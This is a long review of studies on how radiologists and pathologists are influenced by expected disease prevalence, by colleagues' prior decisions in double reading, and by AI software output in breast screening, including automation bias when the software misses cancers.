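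Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common cancer is in the list. In the test set, readers avoided about three false alarms for each additional cancer they missed. The same changes in sensitivity and specificity would avoid about 500 false alarms per additional missed cancer in ordinary screening, and about 57 in the hypothetical flagged list with 5.1% prevalence. If a missed cancer is as bad as 100 false alarms, the software's influence would help in ordinary screening and do harm in the flagged list.

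The software session always came second, which makes these results harder to interpret. The radiologists may have forgotten particular mammograms in the six weeks between sessions, but they would still have remembered what sort of set it was, and they had already practised on it. The time needed for both readings of a mammogram fell from 21 seconds to 13, and practice could explain part of that drop.

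The session also combined a mix of cases that encouraged recall with software that mostly discouraged it. In a clinical list of flagged cases, both influence readers in the same direction, so the experiment can't show their combined effect in that setting.

### Telling readers what to expect

A reader may learn that disease is common in her list by being told or by noticing it as she reads. Al-Bazzaz's readers could judge how common disease was only from the cases they read. Other researchers have tested the effect of being told alone, by showing radiologists the same images twice with a different description each time.

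In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (2011), Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays on two occasions. Lung lesions were present in 15 of the images. The researchers told one group to expect nine abnormal images on one occasion and 15 on the other. They told a second group to expect 15 and 22, and a third group to expect 15 on one occasion but gave it no number on the other. Accuracy did not change significantly, but the radiologists looked longer at each image and moved their eyes more when they expected more disease.

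That finding about accuracy doesn't show that readers kept the same threshold, because the researchers measured accuracy by the area under a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, they ask readers how confident they are that each image is abnormal, treat every confidence level as a possible threshold, and plot the hits against the false alarms at each. The area under the curve, like d′, doesn't depend on the threshold the reader actually uses. If only the threshold shifted, a radiologist could call far more healthy images abnormal without changing the area.

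*Can Prevalence Expectations Drive Radiologists' Behavior?* (Reed, Chow and colleagues, 2014) uses the same design and reports hits and false alarms separately. It describes the same numbers of radiologists and X-rays, so it may be a further analysis of the same readings and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. When the stated number rose from nine to 15, average sensitivity rose from 87% to 92% and specificity fell from 82% to 73%. In the group that heard 15 and 22, sensitivity stayed at 93% and specificity fell from 53% to 45%. These figures suggest a lower threshold for calling an image abnormal, but nine of the 14 radiologists called more healthy images abnormal at the higher number and five called fewer, a split that could easily happen by chance. Health Imaging's *Radiology* quotes the researchers as saying that they had expected more false alarms at high stated rates but did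 not find them.

Radiologists also differed widely when given the same information. Two groups read the same X-rays, and both were told that 15 were abnormal, but one group had a specificity of 73% and the other 53%. That difference is more than twice the change in either group's specificity when the stated number changed.

Outside experiments, few radiologists are told exactly how common disease is in their list. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2016) used a more natural cue, a description of the patients. They showed 33 radiologists 47 chest X-rays, ten of them with a nodule, and either said the patients had previously had cancer, said they were visa applicants, or gave no description. Each radiologist read the set under two of these three conditions. Among the ten who were given both descriptions, median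 specificity was 54% for the "cancer patients" and 70% for the "visa applicants", and eight of the ten had lower specificity for the "cancer patients". Sensitivity did not change significantly.

This result is the clearest sign that an expectation alone can raise false alarms, but the rest of the experiment gives it little support. Littlefair and colleagues report that the radiologists who compared "previous cancer" with no description had a median specificity of 54% with the description and 47% without it, a small difference opposite to the expected direction. In the comparison of visa applicants with undescribed patients, both medians were 51%. One significant result among nine comparisons is not very surprising. A history of cancer is also real evidence, so some extra suspicion was reasonable.

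The lowest disease rate in another experiment was a little closer to what screening readers face. *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* (Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues, 2016) tested thirteen trainee radiologists on CT colonography, in which a computer turns a scan of the bowel into a video that seems to fly through it. The trainees watched the same ten half-minute videos three times, believing each time that they were seeing new patients from a population in which 20%, 50% or 80% had an abnormality. Five of the videos showed a polyp, and the trainees clicked a mouse when they saw one.

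The readers caught 71% of the polyps when they expected a rate of 20%, 86% at 50%, and 75% at 80%. The difference between 20% and 50% was statistically significant. Fanshawe and colleagues advise caution, though, because two of the five polyps accounted for most of it and a real effect should not reverse at 80%. False alarms before a polyp appeared, or in videos without one, rose slightly, from 30% of videos to 39%. The study used ten videos and inexperienced readers, so it could have missed a moderate effect in senior radiologists.

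Psychologists disagree about whether telling people how common a target is affects them as much as experience does. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites two laboratory studies in which telling people the likelihood of a target on each trial made no significant difference, because they relied on how often they had met one. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) cites other studies in which people told that targets would be rare missed more of them, even after long exposure to the display. In the radiology experiments, no statement about prevalence produced a change nearly as large as the one in the Karolinska set. But that set differed from ordinary screening in so many other ways that the comparison doesn't prove that experience has the stronger effect.

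### A stricter threshold, or a shorter search

A radiologist can miss a nodule because she judged it harmless, or because she moved to the next image before looking at it. Lowering her threshold for calling something abnormal would help with the first kind of miss but not the second.

Hits and false alarms give a rough way to distinguish a stricter threshold from stopping the search early. A stricter threshold leaves d′ about the same, whereas stopping early usually lowers it because the reader judges less of the image. The time the reader spends on images without disease is a more direct measure. Finding a lesion often interrupts the search, so the time spent on an image with disease partly reflects when the reader found the lesion. An eye tracker also records where the reader looked and for how long.

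When Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search for rare targets among distracting objects or in X-rays of baggage, people became less ready to report a target and abandoned unsuccessful searches sooner. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains why older research on attention could not settle the matter. That research showed that people on watch miss rare signals, but the signals were so brief that a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist decides that she has seen enough. Her incentive to keep looking also differs greatly between a laboratory search with a target on half of its trials and a screening list with three or four cancers per thousand women.

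Radiologists seem to stop searching sooner when they expect less disease. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, which combines the two papers by Reed's group, gives an average of 8 to 10 seconds on a normal chest X-ray at the lowest stated rate and 17 to 18 seconds at the highest. Different radiologists read at these two extremes, so the gap doesn't show that expectation doubled the time. In the 2014 figures, raising the stated number from nine to 15 lengthened one group's time on normal images from 8.5 to 11.8 seconds, or about 40%. The other group was slower from the start, and raising the number from 15 to 22 lengthened its time from 17.0 to 18.3 seconds, or about 8%. *Does Expectation of Abnormality Affect the Search Pattern of Radiologists* (Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues, 2017) also found longer searches when 17 radiologists had reason to expect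 more disease, this time from clinical information.

None of these experiments shows that shorter searches caused misses. When told disease was less common, the radiologists in Reed's experiment searched each image for several seconds less with no measurable loss of accuracy, perhaps because they had been using the extra time at higher stated rates to recheck parts of the image. But the set had only 15 abnormal images, too few to reveal a loss of a few per cent.

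The eye-tracking results suggest that readers miss disease for different reasons in different kinds of image. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a 2021 review of research on lung cancer detection, reports that radiologists with a high expectation of disease looked for 1.75 seconds at the nodules they reported but only 0.31 seconds at those they missed, which is hardly long enough to consider a nodule and dismiss it. In the colonography videos, by contrast, the trainees' eyes followed the polyp in 97% of viewings, but they clicked while it was visible in only 77%. In most of the misses, then, the trainee had looked at the polyp but did not think it worth a click. Because the videos ran at a fixed speed, the trainees could not stop early, so the experiment could not have detected that part of the prevalence effect.

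### Trained readers and truly rare disease

The lowest stated rate in these experiments was 20%, still about 200 times the prevalence in the invented cleared list. Evidence from much rarer disease is scarcer and less consistent. Fanshawe and colleagues cite an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which radiologists detected markedly fewer breast cancers in a screening setting with a prevalence of 0.3%, and one by Gur and colleagues in which varying the prevalence between 2% and 21% did not affect accuracy for chest X-rays. *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment* reports a similar result for 14 readers and five levels of prevalence. That study again measured the area under the ROC curve, so its readers may have shifted their thresholds without affecting it.

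Expertise also seems to affect how readers respond to prevalence. In *Hip fracture or not?*, medical practitioners judged X-rays for hip fractures. When fractures were rare, experts such as radiologists and orthopaedic specialists became more reluctant to report one, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. Non-experts, including dentists and neurologists, became more likely to report one. If the final reader is a senior specialist, the experts' result is the relevant one, and it is a reason not to estimate her behaviour from experiments on students.

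In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013), ten radiologists and a group of novices searched medical images for three kinds of lesion, with prevalences from 2% to 40%, over four sessions of 500 trials. According to the abstract, the novices missed the three kinds about equally often, but the radiologists missed more of the most common kind. *Hip fracture or not?* also cites this experiment as evidence that experts and novices alike suffer from the prevalence effect, but it is poor support for a simple rule that experts miss whatever is rare. Searching for several lesions at once may work differently from searching for one, since a reader who has just found something can stop too soon.

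If rarity makes radiologists miss cancers, a service might try adding known cancers to the daily list. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence* cites laboratory experiments in which raising the frequency of targets above real-world rates reduced the low-prevalence effect in experts reading mammograms or baggage X-rays. However, Sarah Lewis and colleagues got a disappointing result when they studied the idea with screening mammograms, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Priming doesn't work for mammograms, study finds*. The added cancers may also affect how a reader judges the real patients who follow them, possibly for the worse.

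### From the test set to the clinic

The direction of the effect probably carries over to a sorted clinical list better than its size does. Experts who meet or expect more disease tend to call more images abnormal and spend longer looking. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect the reverse in a low-risk list, though they did not test one. Their figures of 81% and 67% do not predict results for a flagged list, because even a strongly sorted list might contain one cancer in twenty examinations, whereas theirs contained one in two. A clinical reader also has earlier images to consult and is responsible for real patients.

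Clinical readers may also learn less from experience about how common disease is than participants in an experiment do. In the invented lists, a reader has a 55% chance of seeing no cancer in 100 unsorted mammograms and a 90% chance in 100 cleared ones. She would need many sessions to notice the difference even if she learned each true diagnosis at once, and in screening she usually learns it much later or never. She does notice how often an image looks suspicious. *How one block of trials influences the next* puts suspicious findings at 5 to 10% of screening cases and cancer at about 0.5%, so her sense of how common disease is may depend more on how often she sees harmless but suspicious findings than on how often she sees cancer.

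In a cleared list, therefore, the label may influence a radiologist more than the cases do. If she knows that software has passed every image, she can raise her threshold and shorten her search from the first mammogram, before she has learned anything from the cases. In a flagged list, she would have both the label and a steady run of suspicious images. She would also need time to adapt to the mix. Readers' behaviour in enriched test sets may change over a session for this reason, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions*. A radiologist who alternates between short flagged and cleared lists might therefore carry some of the threshold from one list into the next.

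## Reading after a colleague's opinion is known

Unlike a label on a list, which applies to every image in it, a colleague's decision concerns only the image the radiologist is reading, and it comes from someone with similar training who has looked at the same image. The term *alliterative error* comes from a 1967 monograph by M. J. Smith, who thought that radiologists who read an earlier result first tend to adopt the same position. Radiologists have often cited this idea but seldom measured it. The largest measurements come from breast screening.

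### Copied recalls in England

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used the records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between December 2012 and November 2014. The records came from a trial about reader fatigue and included whether the computer was hiding the first reader's decision when the second reader saved hers. It was hidden for 34% of the women. Fourteen centres hid the decision almost always, 23 almost never, and six hid it some of the time. Every centre sent disagreements between the two readers to arbitration.

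| | First decision hidden | First decision visible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women screened | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| Second reader recalls after a first reader's recall* | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Second reader recalls after a first reader's "no recall"* | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| First reader's recall rate | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Second reader's recall rate | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Final recall rate, after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
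| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |

(The rows with an asterisk are estimates for women attending for the first time, from a model that allows for age, reader and centre. The other rows are plain counts.)

Second readers agreed with a colleague's decision to recall a woman about five percentage points more often when they could see it, but seeing that a colleague had passed her as normal made almost no difference. Cooper and colleagues did not observe how anyone read, so we can only guess why. But a recall points to something definite on the image, and a second reader who dismisses it takes some responsibility if the finding proves to be cancer. First readers pass 95% of women, and a pass doesn't direct attention to any part of the image.

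Copied recalls matter in England because most centres recall a woman without arbitration when both readers want to. Across first and later visits combined, second readers disagreed with 39% of first readers' recalls when the decision was hidden and 33% when it was visible. So for every 100 women whom the first reader wanted to recall, about six fewer reached an arbitrator when the second reader could see the decision.

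Most of those six would probably have avoided a recall. Judging by the counts, arbitrators recalled only about a fifth of the women on whom the readers disagreed, if every agreed recall went ahead. Some centres reviewed agreed recalls too, so the true share is probably higher. The images that persuaded a second reader may also have been more suspicious than the average disputed image.

A second reader can reasonably be influenced by a competent colleague's decision to recall a woman, since that decision is also evidence. But the programme treats the second reader's decision as a separate opinion. If the second reader recalls the woman partly because the first reader did, the programme counts the first reader's suspicion twice and skips the check that a disagreement would have triggered.

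### What else differed between the centres

The effect on final recalls is less certain than the effect on agreement. When the computer hid the first decision, the odds of recall were 13% lower for a woman of average age who had attended before and 8% lower for a 60-year-old at her first visit. The difference in cancer detection was too small to distinguish from chance. Sensitivity, counting cancers that surfaced within three years, was 82.4% with the decision hidden and 82.6% with it visible.

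But first readers, who can't have been copying anyone, also recalled more women when the second reader could see their decisions. Their recall rate was 0.26 percentage points higher, more than half the difference of 0.45 points among second readers. Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may behave differently when they expect a colleague to see their decision, or that regular independent reading may train people to read better. The centres that hid decisions may also have had more experienced readers or a different population of women.

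These explanations are hard to separate. By a rough calculation, the extra agreement in the visible group kept about 2,200 recalls from going to arbitration. If arbitrators had cancelled four-fifths of them, the final recall rate would have been about 0.2 percentage points lower, which is the whole difference observed. But the first readers' greater readiness to recall could also account for much of that difference.

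Agreement between the readers is harder to attribute to other causes. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a shift in both readers' thresholds of the size seen here would raise agreement after a recall by well under one percentage point. However, readers who train together and share habits might agree more often whatever the computer setting, and their centres might also tend to leave decisions visible. At the six centres that used both settings, Cooper and colleagues again found fewer final recalls when the first reader's decision was hidden. Even there, the setting was not assigned at random, because the first reader chose it and the second reader could change it.

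### The Dutch comparison

In *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues (2015) tested the same question with a better design, following 87,487 screening examinations in a Dutch region from July 2009 to July 2011. The region hid the first reader's decision from the second reader in alternate months, so differences between centres could not produce the result. The region did not use arbitration and referred a woman to hospital if either reader wanted to.

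Programme sensitivity was 83% in the months when the decision was hidden and 76% when it was visible. Referrals were also higher with the decision hidden, at 3.3% against 2.8%. For every 1,000 women, hiding the decision led to 4.4 more referrals and 0.9 more cancers found at screening, or about four false alarms for each extra cancer. (Chance could explain the difference in cancers found at screening when taken alone, but it is an unlikely explanation for the difference in sensitivity, which also counts cancers that appeared between rounds.)

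This result suggests a different kind of copying from the one in England. In the Netherlands, the first reader's recall was already enough for a referral, so a second reader who copied it did not change the outcome. In the months when second readers could see the first reader's decision, referrals could fall only if second readers added fewer of their own, or if first readers became more cautious about recalling women because a colleague would see their decisions. Probably, some second readers passed a woman as normal because they knew a colleague had done so.

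Arbitration would have removed part of the advantage of hiding the first reader's decision. The Dutch team later asked third radiologists which of the disputed women they would have recalled. According to Cooper and colleagues' summary, sensitivity with arbitration would have been 76% with the decision hidden and about 73% with it visible, but nobody directly tested whether these figures differ. Many of the extra cancers found when the decision is hidden are suspected by only one reader, and an arbitrator can dismiss them. That may help explain why the English centres, which all used arbitration, had no clear difference in sensitivity.

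### When the colleague is senior

In breast cancer screening in north-east Scotland, the computer initially hides the first reader's decision, but the second reader can choose to see it, along with the first reader's name. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) analysed 83,265 examinations from the region, read by 11 people with one to 20 years of experience. They measured agreement for each of 81 ordered pairs of readers using *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average kappa was 0.58, and individual pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.96.

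If two people read independently, they should agree about equally often whichever of them goes first. De Vries and colleagues could test ten readers in both positions, and for four of them, agreement with the same partners differed significantly depending on whether they read first or second. Agreement was also higher when the first reader had more experience than the second, and lower when the second had more. A reader with two years of experience thus seems more likely to go along with a colleague who has 15 years than the other way round.

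The pattern is suggestive, but the difference in experience accounts for only about 16% of the variation between pairs. The same 11 people appear repeatedly in those pairs, and some pairs had read little more than 100 examinations together. The records also don't show when a second reader chose to look at the first decision, so the influence is inferred from the pattern of agreement.

de Vries and colleagues found no link between a pair's agreement and its rates of recall or cancer detection. That is weak reassurance, since 712 cancers spread over 81 pairs leaves about nine for each pair. They say themselves that they could not rule out an effect on patients. Nor is deference a mistake in itself if the senior reader is more accurate, although years of service are only a rough guide to that.

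### Checking a trainee's draft

In a hospital the order of seniority is usually reversed, with the trainee (called a resident in many countries) reading first and drafting a report. The Scottish pattern would suggest that consultants are fairly resistant to the influence of such drafts. But screening readers record separate decisions, while a consultant edits the trainee's draft and can approve it by leaving it unchanged. Doctors may also have acted on the draft by then. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a British hospital where doctors use residents' provisional reports of CT and MRI scans to treat patients overnight, before a consultant has issued a final report.

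Departments usually monitor this work by counting discrepancies. Dean and colleagues took every overnight scan that residents reported during three weeks in 2022, compared the provisional report with the consultant's, and graded each difference as minor, significant or major. According to *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents*, many earlier studies of this type found low discrepancy rates. Because the method treats the consultant's report as correct, it can show how often consultants correct residents but not how often they should have.

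The discrepancy rate can be misleading. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious mistake, and a consultant who read the scans without seeing the drafts would catch 40 of them, giving a discrepancy rate of 4%. If seeing the drafts makes her miss half of those 40, the rate falls to 2%. The department's figures improve, even though the number of mistakes that reach patients rises from ten to 30.

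A comparison against real outcomes is more informative. AuntMinnie's *How do radiology residents affect mammography reads?* describes a study by Jeffrey Hawley and colleagues at Ohio State University of nearly 48,000 mammograms, which six senior breast radiologists read either alone or with a trainee. Radiology Business reports that the seniors recalled 14.7% of women when they read alone and 18% when a trainee took part. They found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women when reading alone and 5.2 with a trainee.

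When trainees were involved, radiologists recalled about 33 more women per 1,000, with no sign that more cancers were found. The small drop in cancers found could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that the trainees may have influenced the senior radiologists without either side intending it. There are other possible explanations: the mammograms were not randomly assigned to the two arrangements, so the cases may have differed, and a radiologist who is teaching may recall a doubtful case because following it up is instructive.

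### Telling anchoring from justified agreement

To test for bias, researchers need readings of the same images with and without the colleague's opinion, and a true diagnosis that doesn't come from the final reader. They should also choose at random which images come with an opinion, because otherwise those images may be harder or easier than the rest. A high rate of agreement meets none of these conditions, and the English and Dutch screening comparisons meet only some, because each compared two different groups of women.

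The closest evidence comes from a trial among pathologists. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), Joann Elmore and her colleagues asked 149 specialists in skin pathology to diagnose biopsies of moles and possible melanomas on a five-class scale from benign to invasive cancer. Each specialist judged 18 biopsies, then judged the same 18 again at least a year later without knowing that they had seen them before. The second time, they also saw another pathologist's diagnosis for a random selection of the biopsies. These diagnoses were genuine, but the researchers always picked one more severe or less severe than the participant's own first answer.

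People change their minds about difficult biopsies even without seeing another diagnosis, so the biopsies shown without one served as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, participants were 52% more likely to move to a more severe class when the other diagnosis was more severe, and 38% more likely to move to a less severe class when it was less severe. The trend was similar among participants who had said beforehand that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all.

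When a participant's first answer matched the experts' reference diagnosis, the other diagnosis had to be wrong, because the researchers never showed one that agreed with the participant's. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that even in these cases, a more severe diagnosis nearly doubled the chance that the participant would revise upward, and a less severe one raised the chance of revising downward by 37%. When the participant's first answer was wrong, the upward effect was smaller, at 46%, and the downward effect was about the same, at 32%. The specialists therefore don't seem to have been good at rejecting mistaken opinions while accepting correct ones.

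This is strong evidence that a wrong first opinion can lead a pathologist away from a correct diagnosis. It does not show that second opinions are worse on average when the first is known. In practice, most first diagnoses of ordinary moles are presumably right, and the trial left out all the cases in which a colleague's diagnosis would have confirmed the participant's own view. Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the difficulty of the biopsies may also explain the size of the effect, though she adds that doctors seek second opinions on difficult cases. But AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) reports that the researchers think they may have underestimated the influence, because some participants may have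 kept notes from the first round and people may defer less when they know they are being tested.

In *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) showed radiologists a randomly generated figure and told them it was a previous radiologist's estimate of the chance of cancer. The radiologists gave their own estimate before seeing the mammogram and again after viewing it. In the second of two experiments, 15 radiologists judged mammograms with and without such a figure. The area under their ROC curve was 0.71 without it and 0.48 with it, which is no better than guessing.

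Taken literally, this means the radiologists ignored the mammograms. Such a large effect is hard to believe outside the laboratory. Half the images showed cancer, some stayed on the screen for only a fifth of a second, and each person judged so few that the researchers had to pool everyone's answers. Asking for an estimate before the image appeared also pushed people to commit to the figure. And since the radiologists believed the figure came from a colleague, giving it some weight was reasonable. The experiment shows that a stated opinion can pull a reader's estimate a long way, but because the figures were random, it can't show how much weight a real colleague's opinion deserves.

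### What copying costs over two and three readings

A second reader helps by finding what the first reader missed, so copying the first reader's opinion reduces the benefit. Suppose each reader catches 80% of cancers when reading alone, and a flag from either is enough. Of 100 cancers, the first reader misses 20. An independent second reader catches 16 of those, so together they flag 96. If the second reader copied all of the first reader's decisions, they would flag only 80.

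If the second reader copies half of the first reader's misses, she never properly considers ten of the 20 missed cancers and catches eight of the other ten, which brings the total detected to 88%. If a third reader does the same, she passes over six of the 12 cancers still undetected and catches 80% of the other six, or 4.8.

| | Every reader independent | Later readers copy half of the earlier misses |
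|---|---:|---:|
| One reader | 80% | 80% |
| Two readers | 96% | 88% |
| Three readers | 99.2% | 92.8% |

In general, if each reader has sensitivity *s* and each later reader copies a share *c* of the misses that reach her, then:

*share of cancers missed after n readers = (1 − s) × [1 − s(1 − c)]ⁿ⁻¹*

With the figures above, each additional reader who copies catches only 40% of the cancers still missed, instead of 80%. Four readers working this way would together flag 95.7% of the cancers, slightly fewer than two independent readers.

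Copying a colleague's passes also prevents some false alarms. A second reader doesn't know which of those passes are misses, so she would presumably copy correct ones at the same rate. If each reader alone recalls 5% of healthy women, two independent readers recall 9.75% between them. If the second reader copies half of the first reader's passes, they recall about 7.4%. The Dutch results fit this pattern, with fewer false alarms and lower sensitivity in the months when the second reader could see the first decision.

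Real readers don't reach 96%, even when they can't see each other's decisions. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 Dutch examinations in which the second reader never saw the first reader's decision. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. A further 162 were found between screening rounds, and six were found because the radiographer who took the images was suspicious. The first reader therefore missed 250 cancers, and the second found a third of them. An equally good and fully independent second reader would have found about 178.

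These second readers could not see the first reader's decision, yet their results looked as though they had copied roughly half of the first reader's misses. Some of the cancers were probably invisible at screening or grew afterwards, and others were faint enough for anyone to miss. Both radiologists could also see the radiographer's opinion, which may have led them to the same errors. Overlapping misses are therefore poor evidence of copying, unless they become more common when readers can see each other's decisions.

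Counting the extra cancers may also overstate the benefit of the second reading. Among the invasive cancers that only the second reader found, 59% were the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Coolen and colleagues note that some small, slow-growing cancers would never have harmed the woman. A copied miss may do less harm on average than a miss by the first reader, though not for a woman whose cancer is aggressive.

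### Why the English figures don't show copied misses

The arithmetic above concerns cancers that the first reader passed. In England, second readers recalled practically the same share of women the first reader had passed, whether or not they could see that reader's decision. Most of those recalls were false alarms, so the share of cancers found could in principle have fallen even though total recalls barely changed. The cancer counts are a more direct check. When the decision was hidden, screening found 289 cancers that the first reader had not recalled (0.76 per 1,000 women), compared with 584 (0.79 per 1,000) when it was visible.

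If second readers had copied half of their colleagues' misses whenever they could see them, the second figure should have been close to 0.38. Allowing for chance, the counts are hard to reconcile with a reduction of more than about a tenth, unless some other difference between the centres concealed it. English second readers seem to have copied recalls instead. Fewer cases then go to the arbitrator, which adds false alarms but may also lead to the recall of a few cancers that an arbitrator would have dismissed.

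The results may differ from those of the Dutch months because the two countries had different rules on disagreement. English readers who suspected something that a colleague had passed sent the case to arbitration, where others would share the decision. Dutch readers in the same position sent the woman to hospital on their own judgement, against a colleague's recorded opinion, so they may have needed to feel surer first.

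## Reading after an AI verdict is shown

A second reader in breast screening usually learns only whether the first reader would recall the woman. Software can show the reader a risk category or score for the whole examination, marks on suspicious spots, or a complete draft report. Depending on its form, this output may change where she looks, how long she searches, or how seriously she takes what she finds.

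### Labels, marks and drafts

A category or score covers the whole examination without pointing to any part of it, so it mainly changes what the reader expects. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), twelve Dutch screening radiologists read mammograms with a program that displayed one of four risk categories as soon as a mammogram opened. They spent 20 seconds on mammograms in the "low" category, compared with 25 seconds on the same mammograms without the program, and 47 seconds instead of 37 on those in the "medium-high" category. They seem to have used the category to decide how hard to look, much as radiologists in the prevalence experiments searched longer when they expected more disease.

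Marks also affect where the reader looks. The Dutch radiologists could press a button to display marks, with a score for each marked spot. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, reports that their gaze covered 7.5% of the breast area before they pressed it and 4.7% afterwards. Part of that drop is expected, because a radiologist who has just looked over the whole breast has less reason to do so again. But once marks are on the screen, the reader can easily treat an unmarked area as one that the software has checked and cleared.

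A draft report contains a conclusion that the radiologist can sign. If the draft describes a finding that isn't there, she can check that sentence against the image, but she has to spot an omitted finding without any help from the text.

The software's output can also change how a reader weighs a finding without making her look at the image again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons trainees gave for revising their assessments of mammograms after seeing the software's results. When they changed the diagnostic category, some said the software had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the software.

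### Cancers that the software missed

Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham tested what happens when the software is wrong (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*, published in full in *Radiology*, July 2026). Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without software while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with a commercial program from Lunit, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more on a scale of 0 to 100.

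The researchers chose mammograms on which the software was often wrong. Of the 40 women with cancer, the software had found the cancer in 26 and missed it in 14. Of the 20 women without cancer, it had raised a false alarm in 14 and correctly flagged nothing in six.

For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of these cancers alone and five or six with the software. For the software's 14 false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. A typical reader judged three of these healthy women normal when reading alone and five or six with the software, even though it had marked all of them.

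The eye tracker recorded much smaller changes. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second instead of 0.47, which is about one fewer in half a minute. On the false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract attributes them to the false alarms.)

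Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) attributes the missed cancers to reduced search effort. That may be part of the explanation, but a drop of one fixation is a weak explanation for missing nearly half of the cancers the readers had found alone. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI hadn't marked it. The published averages don't show which readers never looked at the cancer and which looked but dismissed it.

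### Why the false alarms did less harm

A mark directs the reader to one spot, which she can inspect and reject in a few seconds. When a mark is missing, she can catch the software's error only by searching the whole image as carefully as she would alone. The researchers similarly think that readers reviewed the false marks quickly and superficially. This would explain why false marks did less harm than missing ones, but not why readers did better on the false alarms than they had without software.

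The scores beside the marks may explain some of the improvement. AuntMinnie reproduces a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when reading alone, but only two did with the software. The researchers counted the case as a false alarm because the software had marked it at all. A reader already worried about one of the marked spots may have found a score of 35 out of 100 mildly reassuring, or she may have been worried about a different spot that the software left unmarked.

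The readers may also simply have become stricter. In the second round, they recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the software had missed and fewer of the healthy women it had flagged. On the usual bell-curve assumption, a stricter threshold that reduced recalls of these healthy women from 79% to 61% would also have reduced detection of the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%. Detection actually fell to 39%, but with 14 cancers, the gap between 51% and 39% is less than two cancers for a typical reader.

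The software could have caused this stricter threshold, but so could practice, boredom or familiarity with the set, because every reader read without software first. The same doubt applies to the software session of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, in which recalls also fell in both groups of women. But according to Hall, the readers' fixations changed only on images where the software was wrong. This suggests that the software was the cause, because practice should have affected the other images too.

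Other experiments suggest that false marks can do harm. *The message matters*, a paper on how software presents its advice, cites several laboratory studies in which incorrect prompts increased false alarms. These studies agree with Chen's group about missed cancers. People missed a cancer more often when a prompt failed to highlight it than when they had no prompts at all. The improvement in false alarms may therefore depend on the readers' experience, or on software that marks many regions with low scores. Even with the improvement, a typical reader recalled eight or nine of the 14 healthy women.

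### Planted errors and experienced readers

An earlier experiment used an invented AI system so that the researchers could choose its mistakes. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to assign each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale from no sign of cancer to findings highly suggestive of it. The screen showed a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system. It also showed a heatmap, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The suggested category was correct for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

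| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. The very experienced group scored about the same, and the other two groups scored lower because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and rejected some of the right ones.

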